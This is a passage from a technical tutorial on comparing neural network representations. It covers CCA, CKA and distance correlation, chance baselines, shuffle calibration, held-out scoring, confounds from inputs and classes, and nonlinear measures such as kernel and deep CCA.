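Klabunde and colleagues point out that using one row per position works only if the grids are the same size or the smaller one is enlarged to match. The 640,000 rows also contain much less information than 640,000 separate images would, because neighbouring positions have similar activations.

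### Splitting the inputs

Researchers who want a held-out score should split the inputs before they fit anything, including the averages for centring, the principal components, any selection of units and the CCA weights. If the held-out inputs influence any of these, the score is no longer an independent test.

Splitting rows at random is often not enough. Tokens from the same document share a topic and style, so a map fitted on some of them has an advantage on the rest. Each document should go entirely to one side of the split. In the sycophancy data, most prompts have both a truthful and a sycophantic response, and these should also stay together.

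Splitting by class is a harder test. Researchers might fit CCA on photographs of animals and score it on photographs of vehicles. A high score would show that the shared subspace extends beyond the classes used for fitting, while a low score would suggest that the matching directions mainly distinguish one animal from another. Armstrong and colleagues found that the prompts used to fit a map affect how much it transfers, which is a reason to try both kinds of split.

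Distance correlation needs a split only if researchers choose layers, units or components by looking at the data.

### Centring, scaling and reducing dimension

Klabunde and colleagues describe how common preprocessing steps affect the distances and angles between input vectors. Subtracting each column's average preserves the distances but changes the angles. Scaling every row to length 1 preserves the angles but changes the distances, and removes any information in the overall strength of a response. Scaling each column separately changes both distances and angles.

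Rescaling columns does not change plain CCA, but it can change the other measures. In the earlier example, X = (s, 10u) and Y = (10v, s), the models share only the weak direction s. Scaling every unit to variance 1 gives (s, u) and (v, s). Linear CKA then rises from 0.0001 to 0.5, and SVCCA at 99% of the variance rises from 0 to 0.5. Anyone claiming that two models share a geometry therefore needs to specify whether they mean the original activations or the scaled ones.

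Reducing dimension limits any claim about similarity to the directions that remain. When researchers drop components, the first canonical correlation on the same inputs can only fall or stay the same, because CCA can choose from fewer weighted sums, but the mean canonical correlation can rise or fall.

Keeping a fixed number of components, such as the 50 in the JAM study, makes the mean correlations for different pairs easier to compare than keeping a fixed share of the variance. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* used a 90% variance threshold, which kept only 2 components in some models and 22 in another in its sycophancy analysis, so some means cover two correlations and others cover many more.

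### How many inputs are enough?

DINOv2 and several other image models that Yoon and colleagues used represent an image as 768 numbers. Comparing two such models requires fitting 1,536 weights for each canonical pair. With 1,536 images or fewer, at least one canonical correlation must equal 1, whatever the models have learned.

A simplified calculation shows how accuracy improves with more inputs. Suppose we already know one model's canonical variate and only need to estimate the matching weights in the other model by regression. If the true correlation is ρ, the other model has p units and there are n independent inputs with normally distributed activations, the estimated variate's correlation with the true one is roughly

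√( ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ²) · p / (n − p − 1)) )

The table applies this formula to models of width 768. It also gives the average mean square canonical correlation for two unrelated models, which is 768/(n − 1).

| Inputs per unit of one model | Total inputs | Mean square for unrelated models | Accuracy of the variate if ρ = 0.3 | Accuracy of the variate if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,536 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
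| 5 | 3,840 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 7,680 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 38,400 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.998 |

Ten inputs per unit may be enough to recover a strong shared direction, but a weak one needs about fifty. Real CCA needs more than this because it has to estimate the weights in both models at once. Bykhovskaya and Gorin's result on estimated variates also suggests that these figures are too low.

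Researchers who cannot collect 38,400 images can reduce each model's representation to 50 principal components. At 50 images per component, they then need only 2,500 images, but their conclusions apply only to those components. Token counts require more caution because 38,400 tokens from 100 documents provide far fewer than 38,400 independent inputs.

### Computing and reporting the scores

Different measures can give very different scores for the same models. For Gemma 2 and DINOv2 on one set of correct captions, Yoon and colleagues found a first canonical correlation of 0.94, an SVCCA score of 0.43 and a CKA score of 0.29. Reporting only one score could therefore make the models look nearly identical or quite different. The first correlation covers only the best of 50 canonical pairs, while the SVCCA score is an average across 10 pairs.

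Publishing the full list of canonical correlations lets readers calculate other summaries. To repeat the comparison, they also need the checkpoints, layers, pooling rule, preprocessing, number of components and split.

### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Do the models share starting weights or training data? If so, similarity may not come from separate learning.
2. Do the inputs vary in the feature that the conclusion is about?
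3. Does a row stand for a token, an image position or a whole input, and how did the researchers check the pairing?
4. Did they choose the layers and units before seeing the scores, and did they use labels to do so?
5. How many independent inputs are there for each column that enters CCA?
6. Did the held-out inputs play any part in centring, reduction or fitting?
7. Which summary do they report, and over how many directions?
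8. What do shuffled rows, untrained networks and networks that differ only in their random start score under the same procedure?

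## How high can the score be when the models have learned nothing in common?

Two models that have learned nothing in common can still get a high score. With limited data, CCA and distance correlation both give positive scores even for pure noise. And because both models receive the same inputs, their activations can be related before either model is trained.

### Canonical correlations in pure noise

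Suppose two models each have a layer of 768 units, and every activation is independent random noise. The true canonical correlations are all 0, but the measured ones are higher because CCA finds the weights that maximize correlation in the sample.

The formula given earlier for their average mean square, 768/(n − 1), has a short derivation. Kornblith and colleagues write the mean square as the sum of the squared entries of QxᵀQy, divided by p, the number of units in the narrower layer. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between a column of Qx and a column of Qy, and these centred columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The squared cosines between any one direction and n − 1 perpendicular directions add up to 1. For a random direction they are equal on average, so each averages 1/(n − 1). The matrix has pq entries, so the expected mean square is

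pq / (n − 1) / p = q / (n − 1)

With 768 units in each model, the average score is 768/9,999, or about 0.08, for 10,000 inputs and 768/1,023, or about 0.75, for 1,024 inputs. We get the same average if we take any two activation matrices with linearly independent centred columns and average the score over all possible shuffles of one matrix's rows, so the formula doesn't depend on normally distributed noise.

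The largest correlation is much higher than the mean square suggests. When the numbers of units and inputs are all large, the squared canonical correlations of independent data follow a fixed distribution called Wachter's law. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give its upper limit. With c₁ = p/n and c₂ = q/n, it is

(√(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁)))²

For two layers of equal width, this simplifies to 4c(1 − c). With 768 units and 10,000 inputs, c is 0.077 and the limit is 0.28, so the largest correlation is about the square root of that, 0.53. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) uses the same limit and notes that the largest squared correlation converges to it as the data grow. The table applies these results to two unrelated layers of 768 units.

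| Inputs | Mean square | Mean | Largest | Correlations equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1 | 513 |
| 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0 |

The 513 correlations of exactly 1 come from the forced overlap described earlier: 768 + 768 − 1,023 = 513.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin give a smaller example, with 100 variables in one set, 150 in the other and 500 observations. All the true correlations are zero, but the largest measured one is about 0.86 according to the formula. They warn practitioners that large canonical correlations in high-dimensional data do not imply that two data sets are dependent.

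The largest correlation varies very little from one sample of noise to another. For 768 units and 10,000 inputs, the formulas imply a typical variation of about 0.002, so a measured value of 0.56, though only slightly above chance, would be strong evidence of a relation. Yang (2020), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, proved the result for any distribution, normal or not, in which extreme values are rare enough. The rows must still be independent.

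Reducing the number of dimensions lowers the chance level. With 50 principal components per model and 1,024 inputs, the expected mean squared correlation is 0.05 and the largest correlation is about 0.43.

### Why distance correlation is too high in high dimensions

Distance correlation is also too high in small samples, even though it fits no weights. Cope (2010), in *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance*, observed that this bias grows with the number of dimensions and attributed part of it to the diagonals of the distance tables.

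Both distance tables have zeros on the diagonal, because every input is at distance 0 from itself. In high-dimensional noise, the distances between different inputs are nearly equal, because random differences average out over many units. After double centring, the diagonal entries are large and the others are close to zero, so the diagonal dominates the products of the two tables. The diagonals agree whatever the models have learned. According to *Discovering and Deciphering Relationships Across Disparate Data Modalities* (2016), the dCor of independent normal samples approaches 1 as the dimensions increase.

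A rough calculation gives the size of the bias. Suppose each model's activations are independent normal noise with r directions of variance 1. The average distance between two inputs is about √(2r), so the diagonal adds about 2r/n to the squared distance covariance between the models. When a model is compared with itself, the entries off the diagonal add about another 1/2. The squared dCor of two unrelated models is therefore roughly

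(2r/n) / (1/2 + 2r/n) = 4r / (n + 4r)

For unrelated models with 768 directions, dCor is about 0.87 with 1,024 inputs and 0.48 with 10,000. Real layers usually have less bias because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If the effective number of directions, r, is 20, dCor falls to about 0.09 with 10,000 inputs. But splitting those inputs into batches of 128 and averaging the scores raises it to about 0.62.

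Székely and Rizzo's correction uses the U-centred tables that they also used for partial distance correlation, which have zeros on the diagonal. Writing these tables as Ã and B̃, the unbiased estimate of the squared distance covariance is

Σ ÃᵢⱼB̃ᵢⱼ / (n(n − 3)), summed over all i ≠ j

The corrected squared dCor divides this estimate by the square root of the product of the same estimates for each model with itself. It can be slightly negative when the models are unrelated (*Knowledge without Wisdom*, 2026). A negative number has no real square root, so researchers should report the corrected score on the squared scale.

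*Rejoinder* (2010), the reply to Cope and other discussants, treats the corrected score multiplied by the number of inputs as a normal variable with variance 2 when the data are independent and high-dimensional. With 1,024 inputs, the corrected score would typically be within about 0.001 of zero, while the uncorrected squared dCor for 768 directions is 0.75. *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013) turned the corrected score into a significance test based on Student's t distribution.

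Even with the correction, the score can be low when two representations are closely related. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications* (2017) notes that the population dCor is close to 0 when one vector has few dimensions and the other has many. Suppose one model has a single normally distributed unit, and the other has an exact copy of it among 768 independent units of equal variance. The second model determines the first, but their population dCor is only about 0.18. A low score between representations of very different dimension is therefore weak evidence that they are unrelated.

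### Scoring on held-out inputs

Scoring CCA on held-out inputs removes most of its upward bias. Suppose we give the noise models, with 768 units each, 10,000 inputs and fit CCA on half of them. The largest correlation on that half is about 0.72. On the other half, the same weights give a correlation near 0, typically within about 0.014, because they were fitted to chance patterns that don't recur there.

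The CCA weights must stay fixed, because running CCA again on the second half would again give a largest correlation of about 0.72. Held-out correlations can be negative, and taking their absolute values or squares before averaging would bring back some of the upward bias.

Held-out scores tend to be too low when the models are related, because the estimated weights are imperfect. In the earlier regression example, with ten inputs per unit and a true correlation of 0.3, the estimated variate had a correlation of 0.69 with the true one, so its held-out correlation with the other model would be about 0.3 × 0.69, or 0.21. Repeating the analysis with more fitting inputs helps show whether a low score comes from a weak relation or too little data. If the score keeps rising as inputs are added, the true correlation is probably higher than the score.

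### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Shuffling works for any similarity measure, including those that fit no weights. Gröger, Wen and Brbić use it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to put scores on a scale where 0 means no more similarity than chance would produce. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the score s with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Do this K times.
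3. Sort the K shuffled scores and the real one in increasing order. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of false positives. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Rescale the score, where s_max is the highest possible value, usually 1:

   calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

The shuffled scores also give a p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1). With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

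Suppose the first canonical correlation between two layers of 768 units is 0.60. With 10,000 inputs, the threshold is about 0.53, so the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.15. With 50,000 inputs, the threshold falls to about 0.25 and the calibrated score rises to 0.47.

An example with linear CKA shows why the formula divides by s_max − τ. Suppose all units have the same variance, and each of the 768 units in one model has a correlation of 0.5 with one unit in the other model and none with the rest. The true CKA is 0.25. With 1,024 inputs, noise raises the measured CKA to about 0.57, while shuffled pairs score about 0.43. Subtracting 0.43 leaves 0.14, and dividing that by 1 − 0.43 restores the true value of 0.25. In practice the result is slightly lower because the threshold τ is above the average shuffled score.

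The rescaled value depends on how the score is expressed. In the example with 10,000 inputs, squaring both 0.60 and 0.53 before calibration lowers the result from 0.15 to 0.11. Calibrated dCor and calibrated squared dCor therefore differ, although their p-values are the same.

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on independent noise, using 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths of 128 to 2,048. The uncalibrated scores behaved differently from measure to measure:

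| Measure | Score for unrelated noise |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rises with width relative to the number of inputs |
| Mean canonical correlation | Highest when the width is close to the number of inputs, then falls |
| PWCCA | Approaches 1 once the width reaches the number of inputs |
| SVCCA | Changes little with width |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) | k/(n − 1), regardless of width |

The mean canonical correlation falls again in very wide layers because the sum of the correlations is divided by the number of units, but at most n − 1 correlations can be nonzero for n inputs. SVCCA changed little because Gröger and colleagues kept a small, fixed number of components, so this result may not extend to versions that keep a fixed share of the variance. mKNN is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that both representations have in common. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs,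 its chance level is about 0.01.

Calibration brought the scores for unrelated noise to zero, including noise with many extreme values, and kept false positives at or below 5%. When the researchers added a shared signal, the method detected it more often as the signal grew stronger. For CKA, the results closely matched those from an existing CKA-specific correction. The researchers recommend at least 200 shuffles.

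### Choosing the best pair of layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs. If the layers were unrelated and the 144 scores were independent, each score would have a 5% chance of exceeding its own 5% threshold, and at least one would do so more than 99.9% of the time. Scores for neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which lowers that probability but still leaves it above 5%.

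Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers. The highest CKA across layer pairs rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest calibrated score did not remove the inflation, because the search still selected the pair that scored highest by chance.

The solution is to repeat the whole search for every shuffle. Each repetition applies the same shuffle to all layers of one model, computes the full table of scores and records its maximum. The observed maximum must exceed a threshold set from these recorded maxima. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the relations between layers within each model. With this correction, the calibrated scores stayed stable however many layers the models had.

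Researchers can use the same procedure for other choices they make after seeing the scores, such as the number of principal components, by repeating the choice in every shuffle. Alternatively, they can choose the layers on some inputs and report the score on others. These corrections matter in published research, where calibration greatly weakened an apparent trend towards greater similarity in larger models.

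### When free shuffling gives the wrong answer

The p-value is valid only if the rows are exchangeable, meaning that every way of pairing the two models' rows would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Separate photographs drawn at random satisfy this, but tokens from the same document, frames from the same video and several captions for one photograph usually don't.

Suppose 100 documents supply 38,400 tokens, and researchers keep 50 principal components per model. In an extreme case, each model gives every token in a document the same representation. Each model then has at most 100 distinct rows, which span at most 99 dimensions after centring. Two 50-dimensional subspaces of that space must share at least one direction, so at least one canonical correlation is 1 even if the models are unrelated. If researchers shuffle the tokens freely to get a baseline, the largest correlation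 is only about 0.07, so they would wrongly conclude that the models are related when the agreement comes from having only 100 documents.

Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. One option is to exchange whole documents, keeping each document's tokens together and in order. This requires documents of equal length, or pooling each document into a single row. Another is to shuffle only within documents, which tests whether the models have anything in common beyond which document a token came from.

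### Agreement that comes from the inputs

Even a well-designed shuffle cannot show that the models learned anything. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels of a colour image takes a weighted sum of 27 numbers. Suppose two untrained networks each start with 64 such filters, with random weights, and each row represents one position in one image. Before the ReLU, the two layers generally span the same subspace, the set of all weighted sums of the 27 numbers, so all 27 canonical correlations are 1, even on held-out images. Shuffling would correctly show a highly significant relation, but that relation comes entirely from the images.

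Comparing untrained networks of the same design can show how much agreement the inputs produce. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed that linear CKA can be higher between random networks than between trained ones. They compared the first layers of ResNet-18 image classifiers on 20 CIFAR-10 photographs. Two random networks, made by adding a lot of noise to every weight of a trained one, had a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95. With so few photographs, small-sample bias may have raised both scores, but it does not explain why the random pair scored higher.

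They attribute this to the photographs themselves. Images with similar pixels tend to have similar representations in early layers, whatever the weights are. To remove this effect, Cui and colleagues make a table K⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as possible from each model's table K:

dK = K − αK⁰

A linear regression of K's entries on those of K⁰ gives α. Deconfounded CKA is the CKA of the two remaining tables after a technical adjustment. It was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which reverses the order. Researchers can use partial distance correlation for the same purpose, with the raw inputs as the third representation.

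In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs scored above the 95% range for pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer.

| Block of layers | CKA, noise added | CKA, weights shuffled | Deconfounded CKA, noise added | Deconfounded CKA, weights shuffled |
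|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deconfounding clearly helped in blocks 3 and 4. The third row also shows that the kind of random network matters, since ordinary CKA identified every pair against one baseline and none against the other. Researchers should therefore say how they made their untrained networks. Newly initialised ones are the most natural choice for measuring what training added.

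Neither measure could distinguish the trained pairs from random ones in the deepest blocks. Cui and colleagues suggest that the networks' high-level features differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. But the result doesn't prove that the trained networks share nothing in those blocks, because random networks may score highly for reasons that don't apply to trained ones.

Deconfounding assumes that similarity between inputs adds linearly to similarity between representations, which is less plausible in deep layers. It can also remove agreement that the models learned. If training taught both networks to preserve differences in brightness, subtracting pixel similarity would remove part of that agreement.

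Gröger and colleagues gave the same Gaussian noise to pairs of unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero, which seems to contradict these findings. But Gaussian noise lacks the groups of similar images found among real photographs. Shuffling can correct for width with noise inputs, but the result doesn't show that it removes similarity caused by real inputs.

### Agreement that comes from shared classes

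Photographs usually belong to classes, and two models can arrange the classes similarly but the photographs within each class differently. For example, both may place dogs together and far from aeroplanes, but differ in which dogs they place closest to each other.

Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, measured how much similarity can come from classes alone. They took the final representations of 30,000 ImageNet photographs from nine image models. For each model, they shuffled the representations within each class, for example replacing one dog's representation with that of another dog of the same breed, and compared the shuffled representations with the originals. The table gives these scores alongside the average scores between different models with correctly paired photographs.

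| Measure | Same model, shuffled within classes | Different models, correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Linear CKA | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| dCor | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Much of the similarity therefore remains when the two networks are given different photographs of the same classes. Chance explains little of it, because two unrelated sets of 512 directions have a mean canonical correlation of about 0.11 over 30,000 inputs.

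If 31% of a unit's variance lies between classes, the correlation between the unit and its shuffled copy is 0.31. CCA extends this to many directions, so the mean SVCCA score of 0.31 means that, apart from chance, class differences account for about 31% of the variance in the retained directions, with every direction weighted equally.

One column compares a model with a shuffled copy of itself and the other compares different models, so the two are not directly comparable. A model and its shuffled copy arrange the classes in the same way, which two different models rarely do. The shuffled scores therefore indicate roughly how much similarity shared classes could produce between different models, not how much they did. For CKA and dCor, shared classes could account for most of the average similarity between models. To measure their actual contribution, researchers would shuffle one model's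 rows within classes and compare them with the other model's original rows.

Models can agree in this way without training on the same labels. The highest dCor after shuffling was 0.62, for CLIP, which learned from photographs and captions rather than ImageNet's class labels. Photographs of the same class look alike and show similar objects, so a model can group them without seeing the labels.

When models train on the same labels, the labels can explain a shared subspace. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts shared a subspace of about ten dimensions in their last hidden layer, which matches the number of classes. These networks may share only the directions needed to predict the labels.

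### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Are the two sets of activations related at all? | Shuffle all rows, or whole groups if the rows are grouped |
| How well does a fitted linear match work on new inputs? | Score it on held-out inputs |
| Is the best pair of layers better than chance? | Repeat the search in every shuffle |
| Did training add to the similarity? | Compare untrained networks of the same design on the same inputs |
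| Do the models agree beyond the similarity of the raw inputs? | Remove the inputs' similarity table, or use partial distance correlation |
| Do the models agree about individual inputs within a class? | Shuffle one model's rows within classes |

A score supports the claim that training made two models similar only if it is above both the shuffled and the untrained baselines. To show that the models share more than classes, the score must also fall clearly when researchers shuffle within classes. For example, if a dCor of 0.50 fell to 0.05 after a full shuffle but only to 0.47 after a within-class shuffle, this would be good evidence that the models separate the same classes, but little evidence that they represent the same differences within a class, such as those between one dog and another.

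## What does a nonlinear measure add to a linear one?

A similarity measure can be nonlinear in two senses. It may detect relations that weighted sums of units cannot express, or its score may stay the same when one representation is nonlinearly distorted. Distance correlation is nonlinear only in the first sense. It is zero only when two representations are independent, but a nonlinear distortion changes the distances within a representation and therefore the score. Kernel CCA and deep CCA aim for the second sense by applying a nonlinear map to each representation before CCA compares them.

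| Measure | Can it detect a nonlinear relation? | Does it ignore nonlinear distortion? |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Only the linear part of it | No |
| dCor | Yes, with enough inputs | No |
| Kernel and deep CCA | Yes, if the permitted maps can express it | Only distortion that the permitted maps can undo |
| CCA with unrestricted maps | Yes | Yes, if the distortion is invertible |

### Kernel CCA

In the earlier three-point example, x = (−1, 0, 1) and y = (1, 0, 1) have a correlation of 0. If we give the first model an extra column containing x², plain CCA puts all its weight on that column and finds a correlation of 1. Kernel CCA extends this idea to very long, even infinite, lists of extra columns. It never writes them out, because it needs only the dot products between inputs, which a kernel function supplies directly. The method has three steps:

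1. Compute an n-by-n table of similarities between inputs for each model, K and L, and centre both tables. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where the width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
2. Give every input a weight in each model, α and β. The canonical variates are Kα and Lβ. One weight per input is enough, because the best weighted sum of the extra columns can always be written as a weighted sum of similarities to the n inputs.
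3. Choose α and β to maximise the correlation between Kα and Lβ, then find later pairs as in plain CCA.

Without a further restriction, the third step fails. Uurtio and colleagues show that if both tables are invertible, the equations for the weights reduce to β = ρ²β, so every canonical correlation is 1. This happens because, for any list of n numbers, there is an α for which Kα equals that list and a β for which Lβ equals it too. Centring removes one dimension but doesn't solve the problem. Plain CCA has the same problem when a layer has as many neurons as the data set has examples, but the Gaussian kernel creates it for a layer of any width.

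The remedy, as in regularised CCA, is to add a positive constant to the diagonals, here those of K and L. This favours smooth maps over ones that treat each input separately. A very small width σ makes every input similar only to itself, while a large one makes the method nearly linear. Uurtio and colleagues recommend choosing these settings by cross-validation, or setting σ to the median distance between inputs.

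In a test of the method on 150 simulated observations, one set had seven variables and the other had eight. Three variables in the second set were noisy versions of an exponential, a cube and a sign reversal of variables in the first. The leading canonical correlations were 0.95, 0.89 and 0.87, and each pair of variates corresponded mainly to one of the three relations. The improvement over plain CCA is smaller than it looks, because the exponential and the cube both rise steadily, so plain CCA would still find correlations of roughly 0.75 for them in a large sample.

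### Deep CCA

Deep CCA replaces the kernel with two small neural networks, one for each representation. For frozen models, the procedure would be:

1. Pass each row of X through one small network and the matching row of Y through the other. Both end in the same number of outputs.
2. Centre the outputs, compute their covariance matrices and add a small constant to the diagonals.
3. Compute the sum of the canonical correlations between the two sets of outputs.
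4. Adjust the small networks' weights by gradient descent to increase this sum, and repeat. The frozen models do not change.

Deep CCA scales better than kernel CCA because it needs no n-by-n tables. But Uurtio and colleagues point out that its small networks make it hard to tell what kind of relation the method has found.

The constant in step 2 keeps the calculation stable but doesn't stop a large network from memorising the inputs. In *Non-linear Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Painsky, Feder and Tishby (2018) describe limiting this by adding two networks that must reconstruct the original representations from the outputs. They also propose limiting the mutual information between each representation and its transformed version. With a limit of three bits, for example, a deterministic map can sort the inputs into at most eight equally common groups. This restricts how much detail the maps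 keep, but not how irregular they are. Even with one bit each, both maps could sort the inputs into the same two arbitrary groups and reach a correlation of 1.

### A flexible enough map always succeeds

Suppose each of two models gives every input a distinct vector. A lookup table can then convert the first model's vector for an input into the second model's. Lookup tables can also convert both vectors into any property of the input, such as its brightness or its position in the data set. The two models can therefore produce identical canonical variates, so the highest nonlinear correlation is 1.

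This argument does not depend on training. Two untrained networks with wide layers almost always give different photographs different vectors, so they also reach 1. Painsky and colleagues describe a classical algorithm, alternating conditional expectations, that shows why. It holds one model's variate fixed, sets the other model's variate to the best prediction of the fixed one, rescaled to variance 1, and then swaps the roles. If each model's vector identifies the input, the prediction is perfect at the first step, whatever variate the algorithm starts from.

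Testing the fitted maps on new inputs exposes those that only memorize the pairs they were fitted to. If we shuffle the rows of Y, a lookup table still fits the shuffled pairs perfectly, but it can't predict new ones. When two untrained networks receive the same inputs, a real rule connects their representations, because both are functions of the input. With enough data and a suitable map, their held-out score could also approach 1. A high held-out score therefore shows that the representations are dependent and that the fitted map works on new inputs, but not that training created the relation.

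It is useful to find the simplest map between two models' representations that still works on new inputs. Researchers can compare a linear map, a network with ten hidden units and one with a thousand, all fitted on the same inputs. If trained models match through the linear map and untrained ones only through the largest network, training has made the representations easier to translate into each other. If trained and untrained models need the same network and the same amount of data, the comparison gives no evidence that training had this effect.

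More flexible measures also need more data. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) compared measures that allow different kinds of alignment between convolutional networks. Measures that allowed any linear map needed more inputs to give stable estimates than those that allowed only rotations. The researchers expect nonlinear alignments to need even more, and say the usefulness of nonlinear measures is under-investigated.

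### When nonlinear CCA recovers shared variables

Under stronger assumptions, nonlinear CCA can do more than find a correlation. Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, proved that it can recover the hidden variables behind two sets of observations, up to an affine map, which is an invertible linear map plus a shift. Their main theorem assumes that:

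- each set of observations comes from its own hidden variables through a function that never gives two hidden states the same observation;
- the two sets of hidden variables are jointly normal, with canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ … ≥ ρ_d;
- the fitted maps can approximate any function, and their outputs are uncorrelated with variance 1;
- there are as many outputs as hidden variables;
- 1 > ρ₁, and ρ_d > ρ₁².

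The last condition stops nonlinear CCA from returning a curved function of one hidden variable in place of another hidden variable. If two normal variables have a correlation of ρ, their squares have a correlation of ρ². Suppose two pairs of hidden variables have correlations of 0.9 and 0.7. The squares of the first pair have a correlation of 0.81, which is higher than 0.7, so nonlinear CCA with only two outputs would return the first variable and its square and miss the second variable. If the second correlation were 0.85, it would return both variables.

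In simulations with ten hidden variables, a linear regression on deep CCA's outputs explained over 99% of the variance in those variables. For computer-generated images with seven hidden variables, such as an object's position and the lighting, it explained about 98%. When Han and colleagues limited the sample size in the simulations, the regression needed about 400,000 samples to explain more than 90%. Recovery of the hidden variables was also worse when there were 30 or 40 of them.

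The theorem does not cover the most common comparison of frozen models. If both models receive the same photograph and give every photograph a distinct vector, each representation determines the other, so the largest correlation is 1 and the last assumption fails. Every function of the photograph can then be computed from either representation, and nonlinear CCA cannot rank one above another. The theorem is more relevant to models with related but different inputs, such as photographs and captions, though nobody knows whether the hidden variables behind such inputs are normally distributed. Han and colleagues extend the result to several other distributions, including the gamma and Poisson.

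### A high dCor does not imply a nonlinear relation

A researcher who finds a dCor of 0.9 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.5 might conclude that the models share something nonlinear. The following example shows why this doesn't follow. Let s, u and v be independent, and let

X = (10s, u), Y = (10s, v)

These models are related only through their first units, which are identical, so the relation is exactly linear. Apart from the order of the units in Y, they are the same as the earlier pair with a strong shared direction, which had a mean canonical correlation of 0.5 and a dCor of 0.997.

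The gap between these scores comes entirely from how CCA and dCor weight directions. Linear CKA, which detects only linear relations, is also near 1 for this pair, so it is a fairer comparison for dCor than CCA is. But linear CKA and dCor still weight directions differently, so a gap between them doesn't prove nonlinearity either.

A strong linear relation can also cause the opposite mistake by hiding a nonlinear one. Suppose s, u and v are normal with variance 1, and we replace v in the second model with u² − 1. The second units are now related but remain uncorrelated, and the strong direction s still dominates the distances.

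| | Y = (10s, v) | Y = (10s, u² − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dCor | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Variance in Y that X explains linearly, with both units of Y scaled to variance 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Variance in Y that X explains with the best nonlinear map, scaled the same way | 50% | 100% |
| Do the errors of the linear prediction depend on X? | No | Yes |

### Better tests for nonlinear sharing

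The last two rows of the table suggest two tests that separate linear from nonlinear relations. In the first, researchers predict Y from X on held-out inputs, once with a regularised linear regression and once with a nonlinear method. The nonlinear method should start from the linear prediction and fit only the residual, so that any improvement comes from nonlinearity. The penalties in both methods need equally careful tuning, because a badly tuned linear regression would make the nonlinear method look better than it is.

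The prediction should run in both directions. If x is normal and y = x², a nonlinear map predicts y from x perfectly, but no map can predict x from y better than guessing the average of x, because y doesn't reveal the sign of x. Scaling the target's units or principal components to equal variance also matters. Without this scaling, the linear regression in the second column of the table would explain 98% of the variance, leaving only 2% for the nonlinear relation.

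The second test checks for dependence that remains after removing the linear part. Researchers regress Y on X and use dCor to compare the residuals (the regression's errors) with X. They then shuffle the residuals to see how high dCor rises by chance. Dependence between the residuals and X was a problem when Székely and Rizzo wanted to control for a third representation, but this test is designed to detect it.

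This test works best with a few principal components and many inputs. Fitting the regression on the inputs under test leaves residuals that have no correlation with X. If researchers fit it on other inputs, small errors in its weights leave some linear relation in the residuals, which dCor may detect. Scaling X's components to equal variance also helps, because the larger variance of 10s would otherwise mask the relation between u and the residuals.

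The two tests can disagree. If X affects how widely Y varies but not its average, the residuals depend on X, but no map predicts Y better than a linear one. A positive result on either test shows that a nonlinear relation exists, but untrained networks can have one too, so trained networks still need to be compared with untrained ones.

### Relations that dCor scores near zero

Even strong nonlinear relations can have a very low dCor. Basile and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral. The points' horizontal and vertical coordinates had a squared linear correlation of 0.01 and a dCor of 0.02.

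They proposed an alternative, intrinsic dimension correlation, based on how many variables are needed to describe a set of points. A spiral drawn on a plane has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the curve is enough to locate a point. If I(X) is the intrinsic dimension of X and I(X, Y) is that of the two representations placed side by side, the score is

(I(X) + I(Y) − I(X, Y)) / max(I(X), I(Y))

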